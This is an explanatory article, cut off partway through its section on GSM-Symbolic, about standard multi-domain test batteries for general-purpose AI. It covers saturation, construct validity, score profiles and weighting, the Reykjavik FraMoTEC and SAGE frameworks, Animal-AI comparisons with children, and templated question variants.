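# Standard test batteries for general-purpose AI, and the tools used to build and read them

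## What a multi-domain test battery is and why researchers want a standard one

A multi-domain test battery is a set of tests, covering several abilities or subject areas, that evaluators give to an AI system and score under one set of rules. They use it to compare systems with each other, and sometimes with people, and to find each system's strengths and weaknesses. The idea comes from psychology, where testers have been sorting tasks and abilities for over a century. It matters more in AI now that a single model can write software, answer medical questions and operate a computer's desktop, because no single task can measure all of these abilities. Researchers have not settled on any of the many existing batteries as the standard, and some think the search for a standard is a mistake.

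### Terms

An agent is an AI system that observes an environment and acts in it over several steps to reach a goal. In *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues (2016) treat a task and its environment as a pair, the task-environment. The environment consists of objects and the rules by which they behave, and the task defines which states count as success or failure. For example, the same chess puzzle can appear on a screen or on a wooden board that a robot has to reach across. The task is the same in both environments, but a system may well solve it in only one.

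An item is a single question, puzzle or episode with its own score. A benchmark is a fixed collection of items with a scoring rule. GSM8K, for instance, consists of grade-school math word problems, and evaluators mark an answer correct if it exactly matches the right one. A battery brings several tests together under common rules. Evaluators can report the result as one total or as a profile, which lists a score for each ability. A profile is jagged if some of its scores are very high and others are very low.

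A model always takes a test through a harness, the surrounding software that consists of the prompts, the tools, the memory, and the loop that passes the model's actions to the environment. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, in one harness and 99.9% in another, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). A score is therefore hard to interpret if the harness isn't reported with it.

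A test is contaminated when its items or their answers appear in a system's training data, so that the system may recall an answer instead of working it out. GSM8K is probably contaminated. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring what Matters* that models do significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind.

A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R, then computing exp(−R²). The result approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. The paper calls it stagnation instead when the top systems are tied well below the test's ceiling, because a new kind of model may spread the scores out again.

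Construct validity is how well a test measures what its makers say it measures. GSM8K is meant to test reasoning, but answering its questions also takes reading comprehension and arithmetic, and a wrong answer does not show which of the three failed. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

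### Two agents with the same average

Suppose that evaluators give two agents a battery with four domains and find these percentages of items solved:

| Domain | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 90 | 30 |
| Programming | 80 | 40 |
| Navigation | 40 | 80 |
| Cooperation | 30 | 90 |
| **Average** | **60** | **60** |

Suppose a firm wants an agent to steer carts through a warehouse, and agents A and B both average about six successes in ten across the whole battery. On the navigation items, A succeeds four times in ten and B eight times. If the evaluators publish only the averages, the firm will expect about six successful trips in ten from either agent and have no reason to prefer B. If they publish each agent's profile of scores by domain, the firm will choose B, and a company that wants help with its accounts will choose A from the same table.

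A measure of spread would not have helped the firm. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) proposes reporting the variance of a system's results beside the average, and calls a system "regular" when that variance is low. Variance can distinguish A from a third agent that scores close to 60 everywhere, but A and B have the same variance because their scores are the same four numbers in reverse order.

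Dividing a fixed number of items among more domains makes each domain's score noisier. If each domain has 50 items, B's score of 80 in navigation has a standard error of nearly 6 points, compared with about 3 for its average over all 200 items. It is also safer to compare systems within a domain than to compare one system's scores across domains. B is better than A at these navigation items, but it is less clear whether A is better at mathematics than at cooperation, because the mathematics items may have been easy. To settle that, evaluators need something beyond the table, such as a human baseline (the scores of a defined group of people on the same items under the same conditions) or item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers together.

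Real totals mislead in much the same way. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked highest on it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

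### The case for a standard battery

Testing a system on one task cannot show that it is general. Pereyda and Holder (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, give the example of OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota at a superhuman level under rigid conditions. When OpenAI opened it to the public, players beat it with simple exploits that a human opponent would have adapted to. The example supports varying the conditions within a domain at least as much as it supports adding domains, and a good battery would do both. Evidence for adding domains comes from tests that span several of them. *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) tested models on robotics, games and several other kinds of task in one suite. GPT-5, which the paper considered the strongest general-purpose model at the time, struggled with cooperative play and with questions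 about three-dimensional space. GPT-5 is now several generations old, but performance is still uneven across domains. Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniaBench*, ran frontier models as agents across a wide range of applications and again found distinct profiles and specialisation by domain.

A broad battery also lets evaluators check construct validity by correlating scores on different tests, which they cannot do with a single benchmark. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the reasoning with two mathematics tests, MATH and the much harder FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should tend to be above average on the other. Psychologists call this convergent validity. Discriminant validity requires that a test correlate less strongly with tests of something else.

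A standard battery also makes results comparable. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) criticizes general benchmarks, but the history it recounts is a good argument for common rules. Before the US government's FERET programme began in 1993, only a few developers of face-recognition algorithms reported results on a shared database, and almost nobody separated training images from test images in a standard way, so there was no sound way to compare algorithms. Speech recognition and machine translation had already adopted common rules in the 1980s, with public training data, one task for all competitors, and a referee to score the results. Researchers who used to get new results twice a year could now check an idea every hour.

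Agent research still has the older problem. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) describes two research groups that each claim their household agent is general, one because it handles objects well and the other because it navigates well. A benchmark that tested only object handling would unfairly favour the first agent, so common rules are not enough. The tests also have to cover both skills and report a separate score for each, as a battery with a profile does.

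Bieger and colleagues list several groups who would want such a profile: developers looking for what to fix, users deciding whether a system suits their task, teachers choosing a method that the system will respond to, and adversaries trying to avoid its strengths. Publishing a detailed profile could therefore help people working against the system too.

The remaining argument for a wide suite is that it is harder for developers to optimise for narrowly. Raising one score by 20 points lifts the average by 5 points in a suite of four tests, but by only half a point in a suite of forty. Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text benchmarks and found that 29 had a saturation index of 0.7 or more. Keeping the test items private did not seem to reduce saturation. They suggest that broad collections such as BIG-Bench, a large suite of language tasks, limit narrow over-fitting.

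I would be cautious about all three findings, if a reader could see how they were made.

The count of 29 depends on how Akhtar and colleagues estimated error. They treated a test of n items as if it had only √n items. When they used n instead, the order of the benchmarks barely changed, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same saturation band. The finding on private tests is based on four private benchmarks. The sample excluded BIG-Bench because usable leaderboard data was not available, so its resistance to over-fitting is a reasonable conjecture that the study did not test.

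### Still no accepted standard

*A New AI Evaluation Cosmos* (Hernández-Orallo, Baroni and colleagues, 2017) surveyed the platforms that had recently appeared for testing AI agents. The Arcade Learning Environment offered Atari games, Microsoft's Project Malmo let researchers build tasks inside Minecraft, DeepMind Lab had three-dimensional mazes and laser tag, and OpenAI Universe alone came with 1,000 environments. The survey described these as an unstructured collection, with no clear criteria for including, excluding or weighting tasks, and compared the situation to the early years of psychological testing.

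The gap was still evident nine years later. In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman spoke of "the AGI era", but neither named a definition or a test. On 10 September the AGI Society, a scholarly association, compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence over the decades. They include Turing's imitation game, the Nilsson Employment Test, which asks whether a machine could do the jobs people are paid for, and a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would take success on eight as strong evidence of generality.

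The comparison has large gaps. It has no Astra results for the imitation game or for the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to originate something its designers cannot explain, and instead cites evidence from earlier GPT models. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several other proposed dimensions either. The association itself concludes that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

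OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, where an agent operates a desktop computer, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it works at a command line. These scores come from separate benchmarks, each with its own items and its own standard of difficulty, so a reader cannot conclude from them that Astra is better at research mathematics than at using a command line. A standard battery would have to be built to allow that kind of comparison.

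### Objections

Bieger and colleagues call the search for a single test, or a standard battery, "futile" for AI systems that adapt. AI systems differ in how they work and in what people build them for, and they lack the roughly common design that lets a tester fit questions to humans. A test is also most informative near the limits of what a system can do, and those limits differ between systems. Bieger and colleagues instead want a task theory and a test theory that would let an evaluator construct, adapt or select the task that best answers a given question about a given system. The same Reykjavik group had already listed requirements for test environments that can be adjusted in this way.

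Their own paper partly answers the objection. In it, they accept that a battery may work for answering a certain question about a certain set of systems, and give a standardised exam as the example. That looked like a small concession in 2016, but it covers much more now because so many of the systems people want to compare are language models that take in text and images and can attempt the same items. A buyer choosing among six such models, for example, has a specific question about a specific set of systems. The objection still applies to robots and other unusual designs, and to any battery whose items never change. Their argument would lead one to expect such a battery to saturate, as systems sooner or later move beyond the range in which its items are informative.

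Bieger and colleagues' second complaint is that an adaptive system keeps changing, but a battery given once records only a single moment. They would measure how fast a system learns, what it retains, and how learning one task affects another. To measure this last effect, called transfer, an evaluator trains one copy of the system on task Y alone and another on task X and then Y, and compares their performance on Y. Learning one task can also hurt performance on another. Many machine-learning systems lose an old skill as they learn a new one, and a one-off battery would not detect the loss.

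A battery could include items of this sort, and it could be given twice. ARC-AGI-3 measures learning within one game by counting the actions an agent needs to finish each level and comparing the count with a human baseline. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a score for completion alone would not show how efficiently the agent had learned the environment. Measuring retention over weeks, or interference between old skills and new ones, would require testing the same system repeatedly, which costs more and is harder to standardise.

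Another worry about fixed tests is that developers can prepare for them. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which a judge designs tasks that neither the AI system nor the human participant knows in advance, and argues that this measures generality better than a predetermined set of tasks. That may be true for a single system, but if judges set different tasks for different systems, the results are harder to compare, and comparison is a major reason for wanting a standard. Writing new tasks under fixed rules would keep the results somewhat comparable while limiting how much developers can prepare.

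The objection I find hardest to answer concerns the choice and weighting of domains.

 

Whether agent A or agent B scores higher overall depends on how the evaluators weight the domains. If they count mathematics double, A leads by 66 to 54. If they count navigation double, B leads by 64 to 56. The data cannot settle which weighting is right, and equal weights are a choice too. Raji and colleagues raise a similar problem with the selection of tasks. They argue that a truly general benchmark does not exist, and that the collections people treat as general were put together from whatever tasks their makers had to hand. Their title refers to a Sesame Street book about a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) also argues that benchmarks cannot characterise broad capabilities, even when researchers aggregate them.

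Hernández-Orallo and colleagues observe that "all tasks" means nothing until someone attaches a probability to each task, so appealing to the phrase does not help define a battery. Different ways of assigning those probabilities would produce different batteries. One proposal gives more weight to tasks with short descriptions, another spreads the weight by difficulty, and a third possibility is to start from the tasks that people and animals face every day.

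Merging scores has another problem, known from voting theory. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treat each measure as a voter that ranks the models. On a formal logic test, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Every model loses to another by two votes to one, so majority voting yields no winner. Gordienko and colleagues searched sets of three measures and found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. Averaging the ranks removes the cycles, but then adding one more model can reverse the order of two others, which happened in 44 of the 57 subjects.

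Gordienko and colleagues offer a partial answer by identifying conditions under which majority voting gives a consistent ranking. One condition is that the models can be lined up so that, on each measure, scores peak at a single point and fall on either side of it. This held across all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they examined. Evaluators can check for it before they publish a ranking. Pereyda and Holder offer another partial answer, which is to weight domains by measurement instead of judgement. Each domain's weight depends on its complexity and how much it differs from the others, so that five near-identical games do not count five times. They have tried this only on simple domains, and the decision to give complexity more weight is itself a judgement.

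Publishing the profile deals with the weighting more directly, since users can then apply their own weights. The warehouse firm can put all the weight on navigation without needing anyone else to agree. Publishing the profile does not solve the problem of selection, because a domain that the designers left out appears in no profile. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) argues that no fixed benchmark can represent the full range of uses of a general-purpose model. Designers can therefore defensibly claim only that a standard battery shows how systems compare on the domains it names, and they owe readers an explanation of why they chose those domains.

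### Four jobs for any battery

The people who build and read a battery need four kinds of tool, whatever domains they choose. Variant generation produces many versions of a task by changing chosen features while keeping others fixed, which helps evaluators tell an ability from a remembered answer. Static analysis means examining a test's specification, code, data or answer key without running a system on it, so that evaluators can find a faulty item before it affects anyone's score. Visualisation plots run records and scores so that a developer can see at which step an agent went wrong or in which domain it is weak. The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of a score by repeatedly redrawing the test's items at random, with replacement, and would give the warehouse firm a margin of error around agent B's 80.

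## Simulated environments that can be adjusted: the Reykjavik frameworks and Animal-AI

Bieger and colleagues wanted evaluators to build or adapt a test for each question about each system. This requires software that lets a tester change one feature of a task without changing the others, and their group at Reykjavik University had already sketched such software. In *Towards Flexible Task Environments for Comprehensive Evaluation of Artificial Intelligent Systems*, Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2015) complained that most tests yield a single performance score, which gives little insight into a system and can't be compared with its scores on other tasks. Balancing a pole or playing a video game may be a fair test of a learner with one goal, but testers can do little to adapt either task for a system with several goals.

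The Reykjavik group then wrote two programs, FraMoTEC and SAGE, and used them to test small learning algorithms. Animal-AI, a simulated arena from researchers in Cambridge, London and Valencia, has been used to test a wider range of subjects, including competition entries, children and language models.

### Three demands and eleven properties

Thórisson and colleagues set three requirements for a test-building framework. Testers must be able to build task-environments easily and vary them, with predictable effects, by combining tasks, splitting them or scaling them up and down. They must also be able to write a specification, loose or detailed, from which software generates environments, perhaps making them harder as the system under test improves. And they need ways to analyse tasks, for example to measure how complex a task is or how closely it resembles another. Testers need that measure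 of similarity when they study transfer between two tasks.

The proposal also lists eleven properties that the framework has to support:

| Property | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Determinism | Whether an action always has the same result or chance plays a part |
| Ergodicity | How far the agent can undo its mistakes and try again |
| Continuity | How finely the environment divides space, time and other quantities |
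| Asynchronicity | Whether sensors and actions run at their own speeds or wait for each other |
| Dynamism | How much the environment changes when the agent does nothing |
| Observability | How much the agent can sense, how often and how precisely |
| Controllability | How much the agent can affect, how quickly and how precisely |
| Parallel causal chains | How many processes run at once and how they affect one another |
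| Number of agents | Whether the agent works alone, among others or with a teacher |
| Periodicity | Which events repeat, as day and night do |
| Repeatability | Whether a tester can replay a run exactly, random events included |

Delay has no entry of its own, so a tester adds it either to a sensor's readings, which lowers observability, or to a control's effects, which lowers controllability.

### A task in 21 lines

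In the proposal's worked example, an agent on a flat grid has to reach a goal. The specification takes 21 short lines and puts the goal at (3, 3) and the agent at (4, 10). The agent can see both positions and can change each of its coordinates by −1, 0 or 1 per step. It loses a point on every step until it reaches the goal, where it gains 10 points and the episode ends. Because the agent can move diagonally, the shortest route takes seven steps and earns 4 points in total.

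To make the space continuous, a tester replaces the two controls with one, an angle between −π and π. In each time step dt, the agent's x changes by dt·cos(angle) and its y by dt·sin(angle). The condition for success also has to change, since an agent in continuous space will almost never land on exactly (3, 3). The agent now succeeds if it is less than one unit from the goal.

This edit also changes the scores, which a tester could easily miss. The agent now has to travel slightly more than 6.07 units, and it still loses a point per time step. If dt is 0.1, the best possible route takes 61 steps and ends with −50 points, compared with 4 in the original task. The lower score doesn't mean the agent performed worse, so the tester would have to scale the penalty by dt before comparing the two versions.

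Other edits are shorter. Replacing the goal's fixed x with 4 + 3·sin(t) makes the goal swing between 1 and 7, so the task becomes dynamic and periodic. Adding a random number to the agent's movement makes it noisy. A tester can also hide part of the task, for instance by reporting the agent's position one step late and showing the goal only on every other step. An agent that heads for wherever it last saw the goal may do well in the original task, but in the moving, half-hidden version it will do better if it learns the goal's cycle and aims for where the goal will be.

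### What a graph of the task shows

Software can turn such a specification into a graph. Each basic operation, such as an addition or a comparison, becomes a node, with an arrow to each node that uses its output. Labels mark the nodes where the agent observes something, controls something or receives a reward. In the goal-reaching task, the control for x feeds an addition that gives the agent's new x, which is then compared with the goal's x. The reward depends on the results of this comparison and a matching one for y. Only a few operations separate the agent's actions from its reward, and the agent can see all the relevant values.

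A tester can see this in the graph before running any agent. Thórisson and colleagues suggest that a task may be easier when observations, controls and rewards lie close together. Sensors and controls off the path to the reward may be distractors. For example, if a tester added a thermometer to the goal-reaching task, the graph would show no route from its reading to the reward. Standard graph algorithms could also search many tasks for shared building blocks or estimate how similar two tasks are.

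Small edits can defeat this kind of analysis, a problem that the proposal calls a butterfly effect. Suppose a tester changes the agent's possible steps from −1, 0 and 1 to −2, 0 and 2. The graph keeps the same shape because it records how the quantities are connected, not their values. But the agent starts at x = 4 and now moves in twos, so it can never land on x = 3, and the task becomes impossible. Thórisson and colleagues think it would help to trace how a task was built, starting from a small one that testers understand and following each known change. Here the history would at least show the altered step size, though someone would still have to work out its effect.

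In 2015 the graph analysis was still a plan and had not been tested in experiments. The group had written tasks about as logically complex as Pac-Man and Pong, along with mazes of any complexity, but had not yet settled which high-level characteristics define a task. It left the software for constructing and analysing tasks automatically to future work.

### The aim of a task theory

Reliable predictions from a specification would need a general account of what tasks are and how they relate. *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, 2016) compares AI with aeronautics. An engineer who raises the wind speed in a flight simulation knows from physics how that change will affect the aeroplane, but an AI researcher who swaps one board game for another has no comparable knowledge. A task theory would let researchers compare tasks, break them into parts,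 build new ones, and estimate the time and energy each requires.

They argue that such a theory would also remove the need for a standard battery, because researchers who knew how tasks relate could test each system on tasks that suit it and still compare the results. The argument is sound, but it depends on having the theory. Without one, a shared set of items remains the only common measure available.

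The draft theory describes a world by its variables, the rules that change them, their starting values, the range each can take, and any relations that always hold. A task is a set of states to reach or avoid, together with the way someone assigns it to an agent. The environment includes the agent's body but not its controller, which is the AI system itself.

Their example is a vehicle with a mass of 2 kilograms on a frictionless surface. It has to travel from position 2 to position 10 within five seconds on 10 joules of energy, and its motor can deliver up to 10 watts. At full power, the energy runs out after one second and the vehicle coasts the rest of the way, arriving at 2.863 seconds. At 0.15 watts, it would save 8.52 joules but take 9.865 seconds and miss the deadline. The same equations show that a steady 2 watts would satisfy both limits, with the vehicle arriving after about 4.2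 seconds with about 1.7 joules left. A tester can therefore calculate what counts as good performance before testing anyone.

Thórisson and colleagues also propose measuring difficulty by the share of all possible action sequences that solve a task, which equals the chance that an agent acting at random succeeds. The goal-reaching task is small enough that this share can be calculated by hand. The agent has nine possible moves per step, and 357 of the 4,782,969 possible seven-move sequences end at the goal. A random agent would get there in seven steps about once in 13,400 attempts. When one task follows another, their shares multiply, so a random agent would complete this task twice in a row about once in 180 million attempts.

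The calculation soon becomes impractical for larger tasks, so the group hopes to build up estimates from small parts. A more basic limitation is that the share gives some indication of the size of the search, but much less of how hard the task is for a system that does not search at random. For example, a program that subtracts one position from the other will solve the goal-reaching task every time, however rarely a random agent does.

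In 2016 the group said that no such theory existed yet and that researchers would have to build it piece by piece. Belenchia's master's thesis from Reykjavik and Camerino, *Towards a Theory of Causally Grounded Tasks* (2021), addressed one piece, the causal relations within a task. Belenchia observed that few if any tests check whether a learner understands these relations.

### FraMoTEC

The first program based on these ideas was a Python prototype. *FraMoTEC* (Thorarensen, Thórisson and colleagues, 2016) describes how a tester assembles an environment from objects, motors, sensors and rules of change, then adds goals with limits on time and energy. For example, a car race needs one object, one motor and one sensor. If the tester requires the car to stop between two points, the race becomes a parking task.

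They tried it on a learner that used SARSA, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that estimates from experience how much reward each action will bring in each situation. In the race, the learner had 60 seconds, a motor of up to 200 watts and 5,000 joules of energy, enough for 25 seconds at full power. A harder version added a pen that the learner had to switch on at the right place, and it could not move while the pen was on. The learner practised from starting points further and further from the goal, then had 200 attempts at each task.

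FraMoTEC plots each successful attempt as a dot showing the time and energy it used, coloured by how early or late the attempt came. A curve shows the least energy that could complete the task in a given time. On the pen task, Thorarensen and colleagues compared the learner with a hand-written controller that drove at full power towards the goal and then switched on the pen. The controller did much better and more consistently than the learner, but it never improved. Someone who needed only this task done would choose the controller, but its better score would be irrelevant to someone studying how systems learn.

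They also scaled a task from 10 dimensions to 20 and gave both versions to another simple controller. The larger version took more time and energy, but less than twice as much. The controller seemed to scale well, though Thorarensen and colleagues note that the result may partly reflect how the environment was built.

Of the three demands made in 2015, FraMoTEC best met the one for construction. Its procedural generation only picked starting values and goals from a range, and its analysis offered little more than the plots of time and energy. It supported most of the eleven properties in some form, but testers had to program periodic events and handle asynchronous actions themselves.

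### SAGE

The group's next platform let testers add noise, hide variables or reverse controls while a learner was running. Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues (2020) say in *SAGE* that it already met all eleven requirements in some way. They demonstrated it with three learners on cart-pole, a standard task in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole on top of it. Two were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning: an actor-critic, which simultaneously learns how to act and how good its situation is, and a double deep Q-network, which learns the value of each action. The third was OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), a reasoning system whose developers aim at general intelligence.

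The effect of noise on the neural networks depended on where it was added. Noise of 3% in the physics of the cart and pole hurt them more than noise of 30% in their observations, and noise of 40% in their actions had no effect on learning. Hiding the cart's velocity from the Q-network did less harm than replacing it with wildly random values, apparently because the network had not learned to ignore the worthless reading. Noise in the velocity also did more harm than noise in the pole's angle, even though only the angle and the cart's position determine when an attempt has failed.

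Eberding and colleagues then reversed the controls, so that the command for left moved the cart right. The actor-critic took almost four times as long to relearn the task as it had to learn it. When they restored the original controls, it had lost most of its first solution, while the Q-network returned to its earlier performance almost at once. ONA learned the original task fastest and handled the reversal much better than the other two.

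In a follow-up study, *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format*, Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues (2021) trained five learners on the normal controls, then on reversed controls, then on the normal ones again. In the main condition, each phase lasted until a learner had kept the pole up for an average of 195 steps, or 3.9 seconds, over 100 consecutive attempts. Every learner's performance collapsed when the controls reversed. For the actor-critic, the researchers also varied the length of the reversed phase from 250 to 1,000 attempts. The longer it practised with reversed controls, the worse it did when the original ones returned.

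The paper is inconsistent about the rest. According to its abstract, only ONA performed about as well in the last phase as in the first. But according to its discussion, the Q-network and a simpler Q-learner reached the criterion faster after every reversal. The discussion's account fits the quick recovery in the 2020 test, so the claim that only ONA retained what it had learned looks too strong.

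The comparison was also uneven. ONA and the simpler Q-learner cannot handle continuous values, so the researchers sorted their observations into ranges. They acknowledge that this gave the Q-learner knowledge the other learners lacked. The same must be true of ONA, which received just four ranges for each of the four variables, with boundaries close to the balance point. ONA also had a third action, applying no force, and ran five times, while most of the others ran 30 times.

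Even so, the reversal revealed large differences in how the five learners coped with a change and what they kept afterwards. An ordinary cart-pole score would not have shown these differences and might have ranked the learners as equals, since all five could master the original task. Both studies used only this one small task, and SAGE would need the larger library the group planned before it could serve as a battery.

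### Animal-AI and the comparison with children

Animal-AI began with a large collection of tasks that its makers adapted from animal experiments. Psychologists who study animals have long needed tests that separate understanding from simple association, so AI researchers could borrow ones that crows, chimpanzees and octopuses had already attempted.

Every test takes place in a square arena, 40 units on each side, where the agent is a sphere one unit across. A tester chooses objects from a fixed list, including walls, ramps, tunnels, transparent barriers and blocks that the agent can push, and sets their sizes and positions. The agent looks for food in the form of coloured spheres. Yellow ones add points, green ones add points and end the episode, and red ones subtract points and end it. Larger spheres add or subtract more points. The agent also loses points steadily over time, and twice as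 fast on orange patches of floor.

The testbed has 300 tasks in ten levels, from fetching food in the open to using tools. Each task comes in three versions that differ slightly, for example in the lighting, the position of an object or the agent's starting point. The designers set a pass mark for each task to show whether the agent has the ability being tested. In a maze with six arms, the agent passes only if it collects all six pieces of food in time. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2025) later released several thousand ready-made experiments that other researchers can adapt.

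In 2019 the makers ran a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics, with more than 60 entrants. Developers received the arena and the objects in advance but did not see the tasks, so they could not train their agents on them. This guards against contamination better than most benchmarks do.

*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) then compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 agents from the competition, most of them deep reinforcement learners, on 40 of the tasks. Four tasks were chosen at random from each level, among those that would run in a web browser, and the children played them as online games.

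Children in every age group did significantly better than the agents on most of the tests, and they also beat the two agents that had scored highest in the competition. Children and agents were about equal at basic navigation, but the agents fell well behind when they had to take a detour around an obstacle, work out where food must be by ruling out other places, or remember that food still exists when it is out of sight. Both groups did poorly with tools.

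A single total would have shown only that the children were ahead. From the profile, a developer can see that memory for hidden objects needs work before steering does. Without the human baseline, the agents' failures on the tool tasks might also have looked like evidence of one more ability that children have and machines lack. Voudouris and colleagues had anticipated this problem. They point out that researchers often assume a task is easy for people without checking, and that children do not reliably think of bending a wire into a hook until they are eight to ten years old.

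The finer detail should be read with caution. Each level has only four tasks, so an agent's pass rate on a level can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The agents and children also used different interfaces. The agents received their velocity as numbers, while the children saw it on a display. The children may have found the tool tasks hard partly because they had to push virtual blocks with a keyboard.

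### Language models in the arena

The competition agents had trained in the arena, but a language model can attempt the tests without that training. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same 40 tasks. Earlier tests of physical common sense had mostly used written questions. PIQA, for example, has more than 16,000 items, including one on whether to make an outdoor pillow from a rubbish bag or a tin can. A model could answer such a question correctly from its training text and still be unable to navigate around a wall.

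The harness sent the model a picture of the agent's view along with its reward and remaining health, and the model replied with a script. Scripts could include commands to move forward or back, turn by a number of degrees, and write out reasoning about the scene and what to do next. The model had the whole history of the episode but received no new information while a script was running. Long moves were therefore risky, especially if something else in the arena was moving, and a model could do better by sending short scripts. The test partly measured how well a model handled this interface.

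Each model attempted each task three times, because its responses varied even at the setting that should make them most consistent. All three models could complete tasks of this kind, but the children outperformed them. (Mecattaf and colleagues give the number of children as 59, but the original study reports 52.) These models are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. The method remains more useful, because reinforcement learners, language models and children have now taken the same 40 items. The Reykjavik group doubted that any test could provide such a common measure.

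Those items are also public now, so a developer could train a model on them. Testers can work around this by adjusting the arena to create new versions that no model has seen, much as they can change the numbers in a written question. Few benchmarks allow this, and Griffiths, Collins and colleagues (2026) still describe most conventional ones as narrow, static and quick to saturate as models improve.

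The Tong test is a second battery for agents that act in a simulated world. Yujia Peng and colleagues at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) proposed it in 2023. Its platform generates an unlimited number of random scenes and tasks, and the tasks involve other people as well as objects. The proposal sets out five levels of progress and grades agents on their values as well as their abilities. Animal-AI doesn't test values, since its agents only have to find food.

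### Universal tests and the problem of structure

In all of these environments, somebody decided what to include. An older line of research tried to avoid that choice by drawing environments at random from everything a computer can simulate. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the idea a formula in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. The sum runs over all computable environments, and each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so simple ones count most. This rule would determine how to weight domains. Nobody can calculate K in general, so Legg and Joel Veness approximated the measure in 2011. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with only eight instructions, used each program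 as an environment and averaged the agent's rewards.

José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe had proposed a related test in 2010. It makes its environments harder or easier depending on how the test-taker is doing, and a tester can stop it at any time and still get a score. They hoped to use it on people and animals as well as machines. In *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, Hernández-Orallo (2015) calls this wider project universal psychometrics and says its notion of a task still needed development.

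The Reykjavik group objects that random programs rarely produce environments with much structure. A room with food behind a wall requires many instructions that fit together, because the wall has to block movement and the food has to stay where it is when the agent looks away. In a language with eight instructions, any particular sequence of 20 comes up about once in 10^18 random draws. Short programs come up far more often, but few contain anything like a room, an object or another agent. Thórisson and colleagues add that BF programs are hard to analyze, so a tester who sees an agent fail in one cannot easily tell which ability it lacked. They also note that Hernández-Orallo's environments are limited to discrete steps and deterministic rules, which leaves out most of what a robot would face.

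The choice of language also affects which environments are sampled. If Legg and Veness had used a language with single instructions for "wall" and "food", they would have regularly sampled rooms like those in Animal-AI, but only because the language's designer had decided that agents should face walls and look for food.

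## Generating variants of a question: GSM-Symbolic and Humanity's First Exam

Testers can vary a written question, as they vary Animal-AI's arena, by turning it into a template, which consists of a text with gaps, rules for filling them and a formula for the answer. A template can produce dozens of new versions. If a model does worse on these than on the published question, it may have memorised the original. The share of versions it solves also shows how reliably it handles that kind of problem.

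### From a question to a template

One GSM8K question is about a collection of toys. There are 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62, so the tube must have held 14. A template for this question could look like this:

> {Name} has {x} building blocks, {y} stuffed animals and {z} stacking rings. {Name} buys a tube of bouncy balls and now has {total} toys. How many bouncy balls were in the tube?

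The answer is always total − x − y − z. Software picks a name from a list and draws the numbers at random: 4 to 40 blocks, 1 to 20 animals, 1 to 20 rings and 4 to 40 balls. It adds these up to get the total, and draws again if the total is over 100. Two possible results are:

> Omar has 21 building blocks, 6 stuffed animals and 12 stacking rings. Omar buys a tube of bouncy balls and now has 59 toys. How many bouncy balls were in the tube? (Answer: 20)

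> Lena has 37 building blocks, 18 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. Lena buys a tube of bouncy balls and now has 71 toys. How many bouncy balls were in the tube? (Answer: 7)

If the software drew the total separately, Omar might start with 39 toys and have only 30 after buying more. Other questions need different rules. For example, when a teacher shares pencils equally among pupils, the number of pencils has to be a multiple of the number of pupils, or the answer will not be a whole number.

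For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) built 100 templates of this kind from GSM8K questions. Their software checked that the original numbers met each template's conditions and gave the original answer, and people read ten random versions of each template.

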